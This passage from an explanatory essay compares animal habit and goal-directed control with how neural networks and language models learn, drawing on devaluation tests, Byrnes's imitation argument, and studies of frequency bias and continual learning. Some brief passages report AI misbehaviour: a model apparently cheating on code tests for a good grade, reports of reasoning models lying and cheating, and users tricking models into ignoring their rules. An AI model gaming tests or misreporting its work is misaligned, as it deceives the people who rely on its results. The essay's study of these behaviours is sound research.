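An experimenter might try to devalue the training reward, the goal stated in the prompt or a goal that the network has internalised. If the behaviour persisted afterwards, that would mean something different in each case.

Lowering the training reward has no effect on a network whose weights are fixed, even though that reward seems to be the counterpart of the food pellet. If developers rewrote the scoring program to penalise correct answers, the deployed model would keep giving them. That wouldn't be evidence of habit, because the model has had no chance to find out about the change. Similarly, a rat isn't showing a habit if it presses for pellets that the experimenter has secretly decided to make bitter next week. If the developers resumed training under the new scoring, the model would be learning from feedback, which an extinction test withholds. They could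 instead tell the model that the scoring had changed. If it believed them and still gave correct answers, it probably wasn't acting for the score. It might be acting for another outcome, such as solving the user's problem, so persistence would support Turner's view without showing that the model acts from habit.

A goal stated in the prompt is much easier to devalue, because the context can change its value. Suppose a user asks a model to collect quotes for an office printer, and halfway through the model reads an email announcing that the office is closing, which makes the quotes worthless to the user. If the model keeps collecting them, the request may have triggered a familiar routine, which would be a habit. But the model may also have missed the significance of the email, or it may treat an instruction as binding until the user withdraws it. In that last case it could be goal-directed,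 with obedience as its goal. If the model stops, it has responded to the loss of value, though possibly through a learned rule about cancelled plans.

An internalised goal is an outcome that the network pursues without being told to, across many prompts or environments. The CoinRun agents would be an example if their goal really was to reach the end of the level. Such a goal is the closest match to a rat's liking for sugar, but it is the hardest to devalue, because an experimenter can't sate an agent by letting it finish level after level. Telling a language model that the outcome is worthless may not work either, because a model that pursues the outcome for its own sake has no reason to stop when someone else considers it worthless.

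Persistence could then be a sign of strong goal-directed control rather than habit. To show a habit, researchers would have to lower the outcome's value within the network, confirm that the network no longer sought the outcome by other means, and then find that the original action continued. They might lower the value by further training against the outcome, as long as that training never involved the action, much as Adams and Dickinson made rats ill while the lever was out of reach. They might also edit the network's activity, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent's plans, but they would first have to find where the network represents the outcome's value.

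An action can count as habitual or goal-directed without innate reward circuitry. But in animals, this circuitry lets experimenters change what an animal wants without changing what it has learned about its actions. Experimenters have no equally reliable way to do this in most AI systems.

### Where the contrast is weaker

Some AI systems receive reward while they act. The network that Wang and colleagues trained on the two-step task took each reward as an input, so an experimenter could change its rewards during use. But the reward mainly indicated which place was currently better, so changing it would be more like giving a rat false information than feeding the rat until it is full.

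Training reward can leave an agent with more than a policy. Q-learning agents and AlphaGo still use the value estimates they learned from reward after training ends. But if their weights are fixed, a later change in what earns reward doesn't alter those estimates.

Developers could also build something like an appetite. Millidge and colleagues simulated an agent on a 6 × 6 grid with three kinds of item and had it learn a separate value for each kind. Changing the weights on the three kinds immediately changed which squares the agent valued most. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* similarly describes an RL agent with a drive function that tracks how far the body is from its healthy balance. An experimenter could sate such agents by changing a number. The contrast with animals therefore reflects how developers usually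 build AI systems.

The contrast is also less clear for language models, because they can represent how people grade them. If a model has come to aim at a good grade, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have done when it cheated on tests of its code, the training reward has become an internalised goal. An experimenter can try to devalue that goal by convincing the model that nobody will grade its work. If the model then stops gaming the tests, it was probably doing so for the grade, although it may instead be imitating how people in its training text behave when nobody is checking. If it continues, the gaming may be a habit, or the model may not believe that its work will go ungraded.

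## Learning by imitation instead of reward

On the usual account, animals form habits through their own rewarded actions, but a language model first learns by copying text that people wrote. Whether a language model can have habits in the same sense therefore depends partly on how copying affects a learner.

### From predicting a word to producing it

Byrnes argues that brains and language models are different kinds of learner, mainly because language models learn by imitation. *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025) calls pretraining a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior". If the next letter in the training text is "a", training directly makes the network more likely to output "a" in that context. In RL, each policy-gradient update is α (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s), where a is an action the agent took and R − b is how much better than usual things went. Pretraining uses the same expression,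 but a is a token that somebody else wrote and R − b is replaced by 1, so every token is treated as an action worth repeating, regardless of its consequences.

Byrnes argues that nothing in a brain works this way. When a person listens to someone talking, the brain predicts sounds, and when the person talks, it sends commands to the larynx. The predicted sounds don't translate simply into those commands. People do imitate each other, but because they want to, consciously or not, and Byrnes traces that desire to reward. Someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, and lose interest if a person they despise does it, whereas pretraining doesn't select what to imitate in this way.

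When a current language model does something skilful, Byrnes thinks 99% of the explanation is that people would write the same thing in similar circumstances. To support this, he imagines asking a model for a difficult proof and guesses its chance of success after each stage of training. The last two columns follow from these guesses.

| Stage | Guessed chance of a correct proof | Gain in orders of magnitude | Gain in percentage points |
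|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – | – |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 47 | 0.1 |
| RL from human or AI feedback | 1% | 1 | 0.9 |
| RL on tasks with checkable answers | 30% | 1.5 | 29 |

Pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 orders of magnitude gained in the success rate, or 95%, but for almost none of the gain in percentage points. Orders of magnitude are the right measure for asking how training found a proof among all the possible outputs, because a random network would never produce one. But much of the gain from pretraining comes from learning to write sentences at all, rather than proofs. A network that chooses at random from 50,000 tokens has roughly a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing one particular string of ten or eleven tokens. The later rise in the success rate, from 1% to nearly a third, comes from RL.

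Byrnes also points out that RL changes the weights much less than pretraining does, and concludes that RL mostly favours some patterns from pretraining over others. In the same essay, Byrnes cautions that models may generalise in ways no person would, as they do when users trick them into ignoring their rules. Byrnes also cautions that the training text is not a plain record of human behaviour, since much of it is fiction or data dumps.

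Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that language models are predictors, not imitators, and often compares them to an actress behind a mask. Byrnes replies that this assumes the human kind of prediction, in which a person expects something and separately decides what to do about it, whereas a pretrained network's expectation is its output.

### Habits strengthened by repetition

Reward may not be what strengthens habits in animals either. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed in 2019 that repeating an action is enough to strengthen a habit. They tested the idea in a computer simulation, not on living animals, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019). Miller and colleagues trace versions of the idea back to William James in 1890. Collingwood's thesis and *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* both point out that habits ignore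 outcomes, yet modellers explain them with reward-driven algorithms. The repetition account removes this mismatch.

A simple rule for a value-free habit is:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [c − H(s, a)]

H(s, a) is the strength of the habit of doing a in situation s. The number c is 1 for the action the animal has just taken and 0 for every other action, so the bracket measures how far the action differed from what the habit predicted. The rule doesn't include reward. Suppose a rat starts with a strength of 0.5 for each of two levers, and α is 0.1. After 20 presses of lever A, the strength for A is about 0.94. If the food then becomes worthless and the rat presses A once more, the strength still rises, to about 0.945. In the earlier two-lever example, the learner with cached values stopped pressing the lever after five worthless presses. Under this rule, each worthless press makes the habit slightly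 stronger, so something other than the habit has to stop the pressing.

Bogacz (2020), in *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, built this idea into a larger model of the brain. One part of the model works out how much reward the animal should aim for, which is none if the animal isn't hungry. A goal-directed system learns which actions bring how much reward. A habit system learns only which action the animal usually takes in each situation, so it comes to mimic the goal-directed system. The two are combined by Bayes' rule:

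P(a | R, s) ∝ P(R | a, s) × P(a | s)

Here R is the amount of reward the animal wants. P(R | a, s) is the goal-directed system's estimate of the chance that action a will bring that amount, and P(a | s) is the habit, which serves as a prior, a starting guess about what to do. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The animal takes the action for which the product of the two probabilities is highest. Suppose the goal-directed system estimates that lever A has a 0.2 chance of bringing the desired reward and lever B a 0.8 chance. If the habit gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, the products are 0.12 for A and 0.32 for B, and the animal presses B. If longer practice shifts the habit to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the products become 0.18 and 0.08, and the animal presses A, although it wants the same amount of reward and knows just as much about the levers.

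Until recently there was little direct evidence that the brain computes the error signal this theory needs. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for the signal in mice. A thirsty mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard a burst of overlapping tones. The reward was at one side port if most of the tones were low and at the other if most were high. The researchers measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum while the mice learned.

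Greenstreet and colleagues found that dopamine in the ventral striatum of mice behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, dopamine rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere. Reward made hardly any difference to this response, and a reward that was larger or smaller than expected had no significant effect. The response was smaller when the turn was more predictable. It shrank as the mice learned the task, and it was smaller when a mouse made the same choice after the same sound as on the previous trial. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. They call this signal an action prediction error.

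They then used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail at the moment of choice, on trials where the sound favoured the opposite side. Over a session the mice came to prefer that side, although the light didn't bias the choice on the trial in which it came on. Light at the time of the outcome had no effect, and mice neither sought nor avoided a place where they received it, so it doesn't seem to have been pleasant or unpleasant. Destroying the tail before training, or only the dopamine neurons that supply it, slowed learning and lowered the best performance the mice reached.

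Temporarily silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had no noticeable effect early in training. It consistently affected choices only once mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time. A simulation suggests this is because repetition can't help until reward has made the animal's choices consistent enough to be worth repeating. A simulated learner with only the action prediction error went left and right at random, then repeated what it had done, and never learned the task. A learner with only reward prediction errors did learn, and one with both learned faster.

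One doubt about this account is that dopamine in the same region also responds to threats, as other laboratories have found and Greenstreet and colleagues saw in their own mice. They suggest that different neurons may carry the two signals. Their explanation of why habits survive devaluation also comes from the models, not from a devaluation test on these mice. *Hierarchical Action Control* raises the broader objection that if action sequences are habits, those habits depend on the value of their outcomes. Rats in one experiment learned two sequences, and they performed a sequence less when its own outcome lost value, although the individual actions were not affected by the outcome's value.

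The mouse results qualify Byrnes's claim that reward alone determines competent behaviour in brains. Some brain process seems to make an animal more likely to repeat an action it has observed itself taking, even without reward. But reward still determined which action the animal first took, so the exception is narrow.

### Copying oneself and copying other people

The error signal for a value-free habit has the same form as the one in pretraining, and neither contains a reward. A language model gives every possible token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The training error is the negative log of the probability given to the token that came next in the text. Differentiating this error shows that training pushes each token's score in proportion to c − p, where p is the token's current probability and c is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for the rest. The bracket in the habit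 rule is the same expression with H in place of p.

The mouse and the network differ in whose actions c records. For the mouse, c records its own last choice. The simulated mouse with only this signal made no progress because it had no good behavior to copy. In pretraining, c records the choices of writers who could already do what they were writing about and had discarded most of their failed attempts. This is why a network can learn to write a proof from much the same error signal that can't teach a mouse to find water.

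Goals also enter at a different point. The mouse wanted the reward and learned how to get it before repetition turned the behavior into a habit. In pretraining, the goals behind a text belonged to its writer or to the people the writer described. Many of their actions were goal-directed, while others were habits, slips or padding, and the model learns to imitate all of them.

This affects what a copy can do when an outcome loses its value. Throughout a mouse's training the reward is worth having, so its habit system records what to do when the mouse wants water and has no examples of what to do when it doesn't. Text contains both. People in stories and emails hear that the restaurant has shut and go somewhere else, or learn that a meeting is off and stop preparing for it. To predict such text well, a network has to predict that people change course when they learn such things. It may therefore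 copy how an action depends on the outcome's value along with the action itself, and then it could pass a devaluation test without wanting anything. In this it would resemble the cached learner with an extra input. (The text also includes psychologists' accounts of devaluation experiments, which is a further complication for anyone testing a model.)

So the resemblance in the error signals is a reason to expect a pretrained network to be biased toward whatever is common in its training text, but not to expect it to ignore devaluation the way a value-free habit does.

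### The pull of frequent text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested for that pull in *Embers of Autoregression*. Autoregression here means predicting each word from the words before it. The researchers reasoned that a system shaped by this task should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter. One such task is decoding a simple cipher, which only requires moving every letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

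GPT-4 also did better on more common versions of a task. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places appear over 100 times more often on the internet than ciphers that shift by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence saying that something was not exactly planned from the beginning when the letters were shifted by 13, but when they were shifted by 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

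The effect is weaker in models newer than GPT-4 that developers train by RL to reason before they answer. In a follow-up on OpenAI's o1, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found large improvements, especially on rare versions of tasks. o1 was right 99.9% of the time when asked to form acronyms from the second letters of words. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and it generally wrote more reasoning before giving an improbable answer.

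More recent experiments change a famous puzzle so that the famous answer is wrong. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) used 30 riddles, including one about a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the riddle needs no trick. Nine models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly and 50.7% of the altered ones. For 100 people, the figures were 50.5% and 80.5%. Nine out of ten of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles assumed a trick that wasn't there.

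Those models answered without extended reasoning, so the result is probably worse than it would be in ordinary use. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that reasoning models did better than others on puzzles altered to remove the difficulty, but still gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time. *Pattern over Pixels* (2026) tested models on images of repeated elements in which one element differed from the rest, and found that longer reasoning was associated with less bias towards the pattern. But in many of the reasoning traces, a model described the odd element, began to work out its true value, and then gave the value that fitted the pattern.

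The stronger models look better on a different kind of test. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a question that many chatbots got wrong in February 2026: whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. Seven open models had to answer at once, without reasoning, and six of them said to walk at short range. As the distance grew, the models' preference for walking fell along much the same curve as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car shifted that curve towards driving but did not override the effect of distance.

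Li and colleagues then gave ten models, at their default reasoning settings, 100 pairs of everyday choices. In each pair, a small edit to one version removed the hidden constraint. When the constraint applied, the five strongest models missed it at most 4% of the time. They more often made the opposite mistake. When the constraint had been removed, they still acted on it in 12% to 19% of trials, compared with 10% for people. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, distinguished the two versions about as well as the human raters did. So by the spring of 2026, the best models no longer simply followed the obvious cue, although some defaulted to caution instead. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

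### Habit or prediction

A familiar response to a familiar cue certainly looks like a habit when the response no longer fits. Fascendini and colleagues also found something a little like the effect of overtraining. They tested how well each model had memorised a riddle by giving it the first 40% and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to get that riddle right and the altered version wrong.

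But altering a riddle changes which answer is correct while leaving the value of a correct answer the same. This is like moving the rat's food to the other lever. A goal-directed rat that failed to notice the move would also press the old lever, so these errors can't show whether a model is acting from habit as the devaluation criterion defines it.

The other possible explanation for the errors is prediction. If text that looks like a riddle nearly always contains a trick, it is sensible to expect one. Fascendini and colleagues consider this objection and reply that the name makes no difference, since either way the models don't check what the question requires. That is a fair reply if the issue is whether models reason flexibly, but habit and prediction lead to different expectations about when the errors should stop. A good predictor relies on what is common only when the evidence is unclear.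 GPT-4's cipher errors fit that description fairly well, because it decoded the letters badly and produced a fluent sentence anyway. The error about the cowboy who leaves on Monday does not fit, because the question is clear. A model that says Monday is a horse's name is giving the common pattern more weight than a good predictor would.

Bogacz's model makes the contrast less sharp because it treats a habit as a prior over actions. On that view, the altered riddles reveal a prior that is too strong, which could reasonably be called a habit. Under the stricter definition, showing a habit would still require a devaluation test.

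### When reinforcement learning takes a larger share

Byrnes's argument depends on imitation remaining the main source of what models can do. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Byrnes still argues that language models get their abilities almost entirely from pretraining. He cites three 2025 papers, by Yue and colleagues, Venhoff and colleagues, and Karan and Du, that play down the contribution of RL. Yue and colleagues let models attempt the same problems many times, before and after RL on tasks with checkable answers. The RL-trained versions did better with a single attempt, but with enough attempts the originals caught up or overtook them. We would expect this if RL mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already find. If a pretrained model has a 0.1% chance of finding a correct proof on each attempt,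 as Byrnes guesses, it would find at least one in 1,000 attempts 63% of the time.

There is a plain reason for RL to work like this. It can only strengthen an answer that the model produces. An answer with a chance of 0.1% turns up about once in a thousand attempts, and one with a chance of 10⁻⁵⁰ never does. Some developers also penalise the model for drifting away from its earlier probabilities. The best policy under such a penalty is:

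π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) × exp(r / β)

Here π₀ is the model before RL, r is the reward for answer a, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and β is 0.1, then a correct answer with an initial probability of 0.1% ends at about 96%, while one that started at 10⁻⁵⁰ stays below 10⁻⁴⁵. The formula has the same form as Bogacz's, with the pretrained model in place of the habit. The order is reversed, however, because Bogacz's habit system learns from choices that a goal-directed system has already made, whereas a language model has its prior before it has received any reward.

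Still, selecting among old abilities can in effect add new ones. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and the pretrained model gets each right 10% of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is one in ten billion, too low for any realistic number of attempts. If RL on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the chance becomes 35%. The model can now produce a proof that was practically out of reach, even though it could already do each step some of the time. Experiments in which a pretrained model catches up over many attempts involve problems it could already solve occasionally, so they provide little evidence about cases like this one. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 essay adds that RL makes up a growing part of training, so earlier findings may not hold for long.

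As that part grows, the animal findings become more relevant, but they don't all support the same prediction, since Adams's rats became habitual only after long training. The early evidence from language models is also mixed. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) reports that reasoning models sometimes override an unusual instruction and follow a familiar line of reasoning instead, even when they could follow the instruction. This resembles habit, although pretraining may partly cause it. Byrnes expects the opposite tendency to prevail, because RL on checkable tasks favours whatever succeeds, by any means, and cites users' reports that recent reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors.

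RL could make the same model both better at choosing means to an end and more rigid in the procedures it has used most. The same commenter suggests that a model that comes to act for outcomes might keep human-like aims because it started from imitation. Byrnes expects the influence of human text to fade as RL takes over, partly because he thinks imitation can't reproduce how people keep learning for years.

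## Learning that stops when the model is deployed

In animals, a habit is one stage of learning. Adams's rats at first pressed a lever to get food, but after long training they pressed it whether or not the food was worth having. This change can reverse, and an animal that keeps pressing without getting food eventually stops.

A network with fixed weights doesn't go through these stages while people use it. If a deployed model responds to a certain request with an outdated method 90% of the time, it will still do so at the same rate after a million failures in separate conversations. A learner with cached values would soon have switched. The model may switch methods if the failure appears in its context, but the correction lasts only as long as that text stays there.

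Fixed weights are less of a problem for measuring a habit than for predicting one. A devaluation test suits a network with fixed weights rather well, because it measures the state an animal is in when the test begins. But if use changes nothing in the model, there is no reason to expect it to become more habitual the longer a company uses it for one task. Developers could look for the stages of habit formation in copies of the network saved at different points in training, but those stages would be over before the model's release.

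### Byrnes's argument about imitating a learner

A language model might keep learning after deployment, with no change to its weights, by imitating how people learn. Human writing shows people learning from their mistakes, so a model trained to predict that writing might come to do the same. In March 2026, Byrnes argued that this can't work for a long learning process.

Byrnes uses "continual learning" to mean becoming more capable, not just keeping track of new facts. His examples are the human brain, AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing itself, and the deep Q-network of 2013, which learned Atari video games with a neural-network version of Q-learning. Each has one procedure for choosing the next action and another for permanently changing its weights, or the brain's equivalent, so that later actions are better. Each can start out incompetent and become expert without an expert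 to copy. Byrnes argues that no set of notes could replace the twenty years a 15-year-old spends becoming a world expert, and that no context, however long, would turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

He then imagines a deep Q-network that starts with random weights and slowly improves at the Atari game Breakout over a million rounds of learning. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trains on the whole run and learns to predict each move. Its developers then fix its weights and let it play by repeatedly choosing the move it predicts is most likely. To imitate the deep Q-network's learning, and not just its play at one level of skill, the transformer would have to keep improving as the deep Q-network did.

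The deep Q-network improved because an update rule kept changing its weights. The transformer would have to reproduce the effect of those changes using only its activity. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would find the deep Q-network's own program, including the update rule, and run it, but a real transformer is limited to the closest match among the functions it can compute. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm produces after millions of steps is to run the steps and change real weights, which is no longer imitation. He thinks this holds even if the transformer can reason at length before each move.

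The same applies to imitating people. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. He doesn't think it can imitate the learning in between, at least not in a way that would extend to years spent building a field nobody has written about.

Byrnes grants that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates. He doesn't take his argument to show that language models are stupid or that they could never lead to superintelligence. He also leaves open whether developers could build a continual learner by repeatedly collecting new data and training the model on it, because the learning would then come from the weight updates.

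The argument has more force for expertise than for habit, which may be simple enough to imitate. After n choices, the rule for a value-free habit gives an action this strength:

Hₙ = (1 − α)ⁿ H₀ + α [cₙ + (1 − α) cₙ₋₁ + (1 − α)² cₙ₋₂ + …]

H₀ is the starting strength, α is the learning rate, and each c is 1 if the animal took the action and 0 if it didn't. The second term is a weighted sum of past choices, with recent ones counting most. A transformer with its past choices in its context could compute this sum without changing any of its own weights. It could therefore imitate habit formation, but clearing the context would return the strength to its starting value.

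### Learning from the context

One experiment comes close to Byrnes's example, though he hesitates to take it at face value. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, 2022) ran ordinary RL algorithms on many small tasks and saved the agents' histories, from their first attempts to their best play. They trained a transformer to predict each next action from the history so far, then fixed its weights. In one task, the agent has 20 steps to find an invisible goal in a 9 × 9 room, and knows only its own position and whether it has just earned a reward. The transformer explored new rooms and earned more reward as it went on, while one trained only on expert play mostly failed to explore. In a three-dimensional water maze, the transformer needed less experience to find the hidden platform than the deep Q-network whose histories it was trained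 on.

This shows that a transformer can imitate some learning processes, but the tasks within each environment differed mainly in where things were. The transformer's weights could already hold the skill of moving around a maze, so it may have needed to learn only the platform's location from context. Even in the simple rooms, it needed a context covering two to four episodes to learn a near-optimal procedure, and Laskin and colleagues name long episodes as the method's main limitation. The goal also stayed in one place throughout each test, so the experiments didn't show whether the transformer would stop visiting a spot that no longer gave a reward.

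A more practical reply is that a deployed model can keep notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, proposes that after each task the model write a few short memories, which stay in its context, and longer documentation that it can look up. In the essay's example, a model has a context of a million tokens and keeps half of it free for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which would inherit and condense the notes. Under this proposal, gains in general intelligence would still have to wait for the new model.

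A note at the start of every conversation may be enough to suppress a single response that has stopped working. But the old tendency is still in the weights, so the response may return if someone deletes the note.

Notes and long contexts work less well when a model has to discover for itself what has changed. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested this in six areas of work. In one task, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names, and scores more if it needs fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so part of what the model has learned is now wrong. The researchers compared each system's average score with the score it got when it faced every question afresh:

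gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. A common failure was sticking to an early wrong belief despite feedback that the answers were wrong. Fixed weights can't be the whole explanation, because the feedback was available to the model. This also isn't habit in the strict sense, because a correct answer was worth as much as before. The tests date from June 2026 and don't cover the strongest models from the end of the year.

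### In-context and in-weight learning as two kinds of control

If learning in context is quick and learning in weights is slow, the first might correspond to goal-directed control and the second to habit. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) provides the best support for this match. Psychologists have often explained human learning by two systems, a fast one that infers rules and a slow one that adjusts by trial and error. Russin and colleagues argue that a single network can learn in both ways, and they list model-based and model-free RL among the related distinctions.

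In the first task, networks learned to sort items with two features, comparable to a line's length and tilt, into two categories. One feature decided the category in the rule-like version, and both did in the "rotated" version. The network saw 32 examples, either one category at a time (blocked) or shuffled. A network that could learn only through its weights did better with shuffled examples, because in blocked training, learning the second category overwrote the first.

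Russin and colleagues trained another network on 12,000 rule-like tasks in blocked order, until it could learn a new rule from examples in its context. With its weights fixed, it learned new rules better from blocked examples than from shuffled ones. When its weights could also change, it matched people, who learn rule-like tasks better from blocked examples and rotated tasks better from shuffled ones. On a rule-like task, the network could learn the rule from its context, so it made few errors and its weights barely changed. On a rotated task, it made many errors, which changed the weights. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, two older language models, also learned better from blocked examples in a related task about the positions of coloured animals.

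The researchers then randomly hid some of the examples in the context. The network learned more slowly and made more errors, so its weights changed more, and it later recalled the answers better when the context contained no examples. People show a similar trade-off when a task overloads their working memory.

Two other findings make the comparison with habit more appealing. *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* reports that both people and transformers recalled past answers after seeing repeated examples but inferred the rule after seeing varied ones. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* reports that in-context learning can disappear after long training, when a strategy that relies partly on the weights replaces it. This somewhat resembles the effect of overtraining on rats.

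But the correspondence fails in an important way, because the weights in Russin and colleagues' networks change when the response is wrong, whereas Adams's rats formed habits while their pressing kept earning food. If habits formed only through mistakes, overtraining should have had little effect. The action prediction error that Greenstreet and colleagues found in mice avoids this problem because it measures how unexpected the animal's choice was, regardless of whether it was correct.

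Whether a response was learned in the weights or in context also doesn't determine whether it is habitual or goal-directed. The Sokoban agent learned to plan through changes to its weights, and a response to something in the context can be entirely automatic, as with the cached learner that had an extra input for the state of the food. In-context learning also depends on the weights, and Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2025) note in *Dual Process Learning* that language models struggle with tokens they have rarely or never seen. In Russin and colleagues' experiments, flexibility means learning a new task from a few examples. No outcome lost its value, so the results can't show that learning in context makes an action goal-directed.

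### Systems that learn during use in late 2026

Most language models still had fixed weights in late 2026. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a November paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, describes the usual model as "trained once and frozen". *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the news outlet Transformer, gives good reasons to keep weights fixed: new training can overwrite old knowledge, malicious users could teach a model bad behaviour, and safety tests done before release might no longer apply.

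Some deployed systems do learn from use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, give the example of Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers train it with a policy-gradient method on programmers' responses to its suggestions, and only 1.5 to 2 hours pass between releasing a version and collecting data for the next update. After this training, the system made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The ride-hailing company Lyft similarly updates the value estimates it uses to match drivers with passengers. These accounts rest on reports from 2025 for Cursor Tab and 2024 for Lyft.

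If programmers stopped accepting a certain suggestion, Cursor Tab could learn within hours or days to make it less often. In this respect it is much closer to the rat than an ordinary chatbot is, but it learns from the choices of all its users together.

In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), small models play simple text games without knowing the rules, then review their games and write notes on what seems to work. Training then adjusts each model's weights until it responds without the notes as it did with them. The table shows how often the models won on new maps.

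| Model and game | No notes | Notes in context | After training, without notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |

By the third round on Frozen Lake, the responses had shrunk to about 70% of their original length.

This may be the closest thing in AI to habit formation. In Bogacz's model of the brain, the habit system learns to copy the choices of the goal-directed system. Here the model's weights are updated so that it responds as it would with its notes, but faster and without consulting them. If a rule of the game then changed, correcting the notes might not be enough, because the old response would also be in the weights. Dong and colleagues didn't test this, since the rules stayed the same.

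Changing the weights can also make later learning harder. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary RL with Fast-Slow Training, which alternates RL on the weights with automatic rewriting of the prompt. Fast-Slow Training reached ordinary RL's best score in 1.4 to 3 times fewer steps, and the model's output probabilities drifted up to 70% less from the original model's. In a run that changed task every 200 steps, ordinary RL raised accuracy on the second task only from 18.5% to 21.1%, while Fast-Slow Training reached 39.8%. In another test, a model trained on mathematics with ordinary RL then learned almost nothing from training on fact-checking. This failure differs from habit because the learner can't acquire a new response even when training rewards it.

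No single method does well at everything. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared eight methods on the model Qwen3-8B and tested them on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. It scored answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well an answer matches the correct one. A method that rewrites the prompt did best on the changed facts, but its score on facts that hadn't changed fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO, the RL method that compares answers within a group, adapted best among the methods that update weights, with an average gain of 1.6 points.

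Another method, self-distillation, trains the model on new material while pulling it towards the answers of its previous version. The model was bad at replacing outdated facts, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. But it did well at predicting from company filings whether a share price would rise, where the evidence is weak and noisy, while GRPO got worse at this task. A value-free habit has a similar pull towards past behaviour, which helps when the world is noisy but stable and hurts when it changes.

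Fan and colleagues had a model with 27 billion weights edit those weights itself. The model received its graded answers and could run itself to see what an edit did. Faisal (2026) reports in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* that in one experiment the model became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 new problems. In another, it restored a damaged copy of itself to over 80% of the original accuracy on image tasks. The model edited its weights in separate sessions, so it wasn't yet learning during ordinary work.

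### What updating the weights would change

If developers kept updating a model's weights during use, a response that kept failing could become rarer in new conversations too, and habits could form and fade after deployment. Researchers could then test the effect of long use directly by having one copy of a model do a task for a day and another copy do it for a month, then devaluing the outcome for both.

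Other differences from animals would remain. A rat's habits come from its own lever presses, whereas a shared model would learn from millions of people's conversations unless each user had a separate copy. The reward would come from outside the model. Cursor Tab has no counterpart to hunger that makes an accepted suggestion worth more at one time than another. A language model would also start from human text and the purposes and routines it contains.

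Continual learning also wouldn't determine whether a model's control ends up habitual or goal-directed. Further RL might teach the model to plan, while copying its notes into its weights might give it something like habits. To find out, an experimenter would have to switch the updates off during the test so that the model couldn't learn from the test itself. Adams and Dickinson delivered no pellets during their test for the same reason.

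## Tests of habit and goal-directed behaviour in language models

Some researchers have given language models written versions of psychologists' choice tasks, and others have measured how well models pursue a goal stated in a prompt. None of this work is a full devaluation test, though some comes close.

### The two-step task in text

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a written version of the two-step task. In each round, the model chose a spaceship to planet X or planet Y. The spaceship reached the chosen planet 70% of the time and the other planet 30% of the time. The model then chose one of two aliens to trade with and received treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of giving treasure started between 25% and 75% and drifted slowly. The researchers added every result to the prompt so the model could learn from its context. They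 ran 200 simulations of 20 rounds each.
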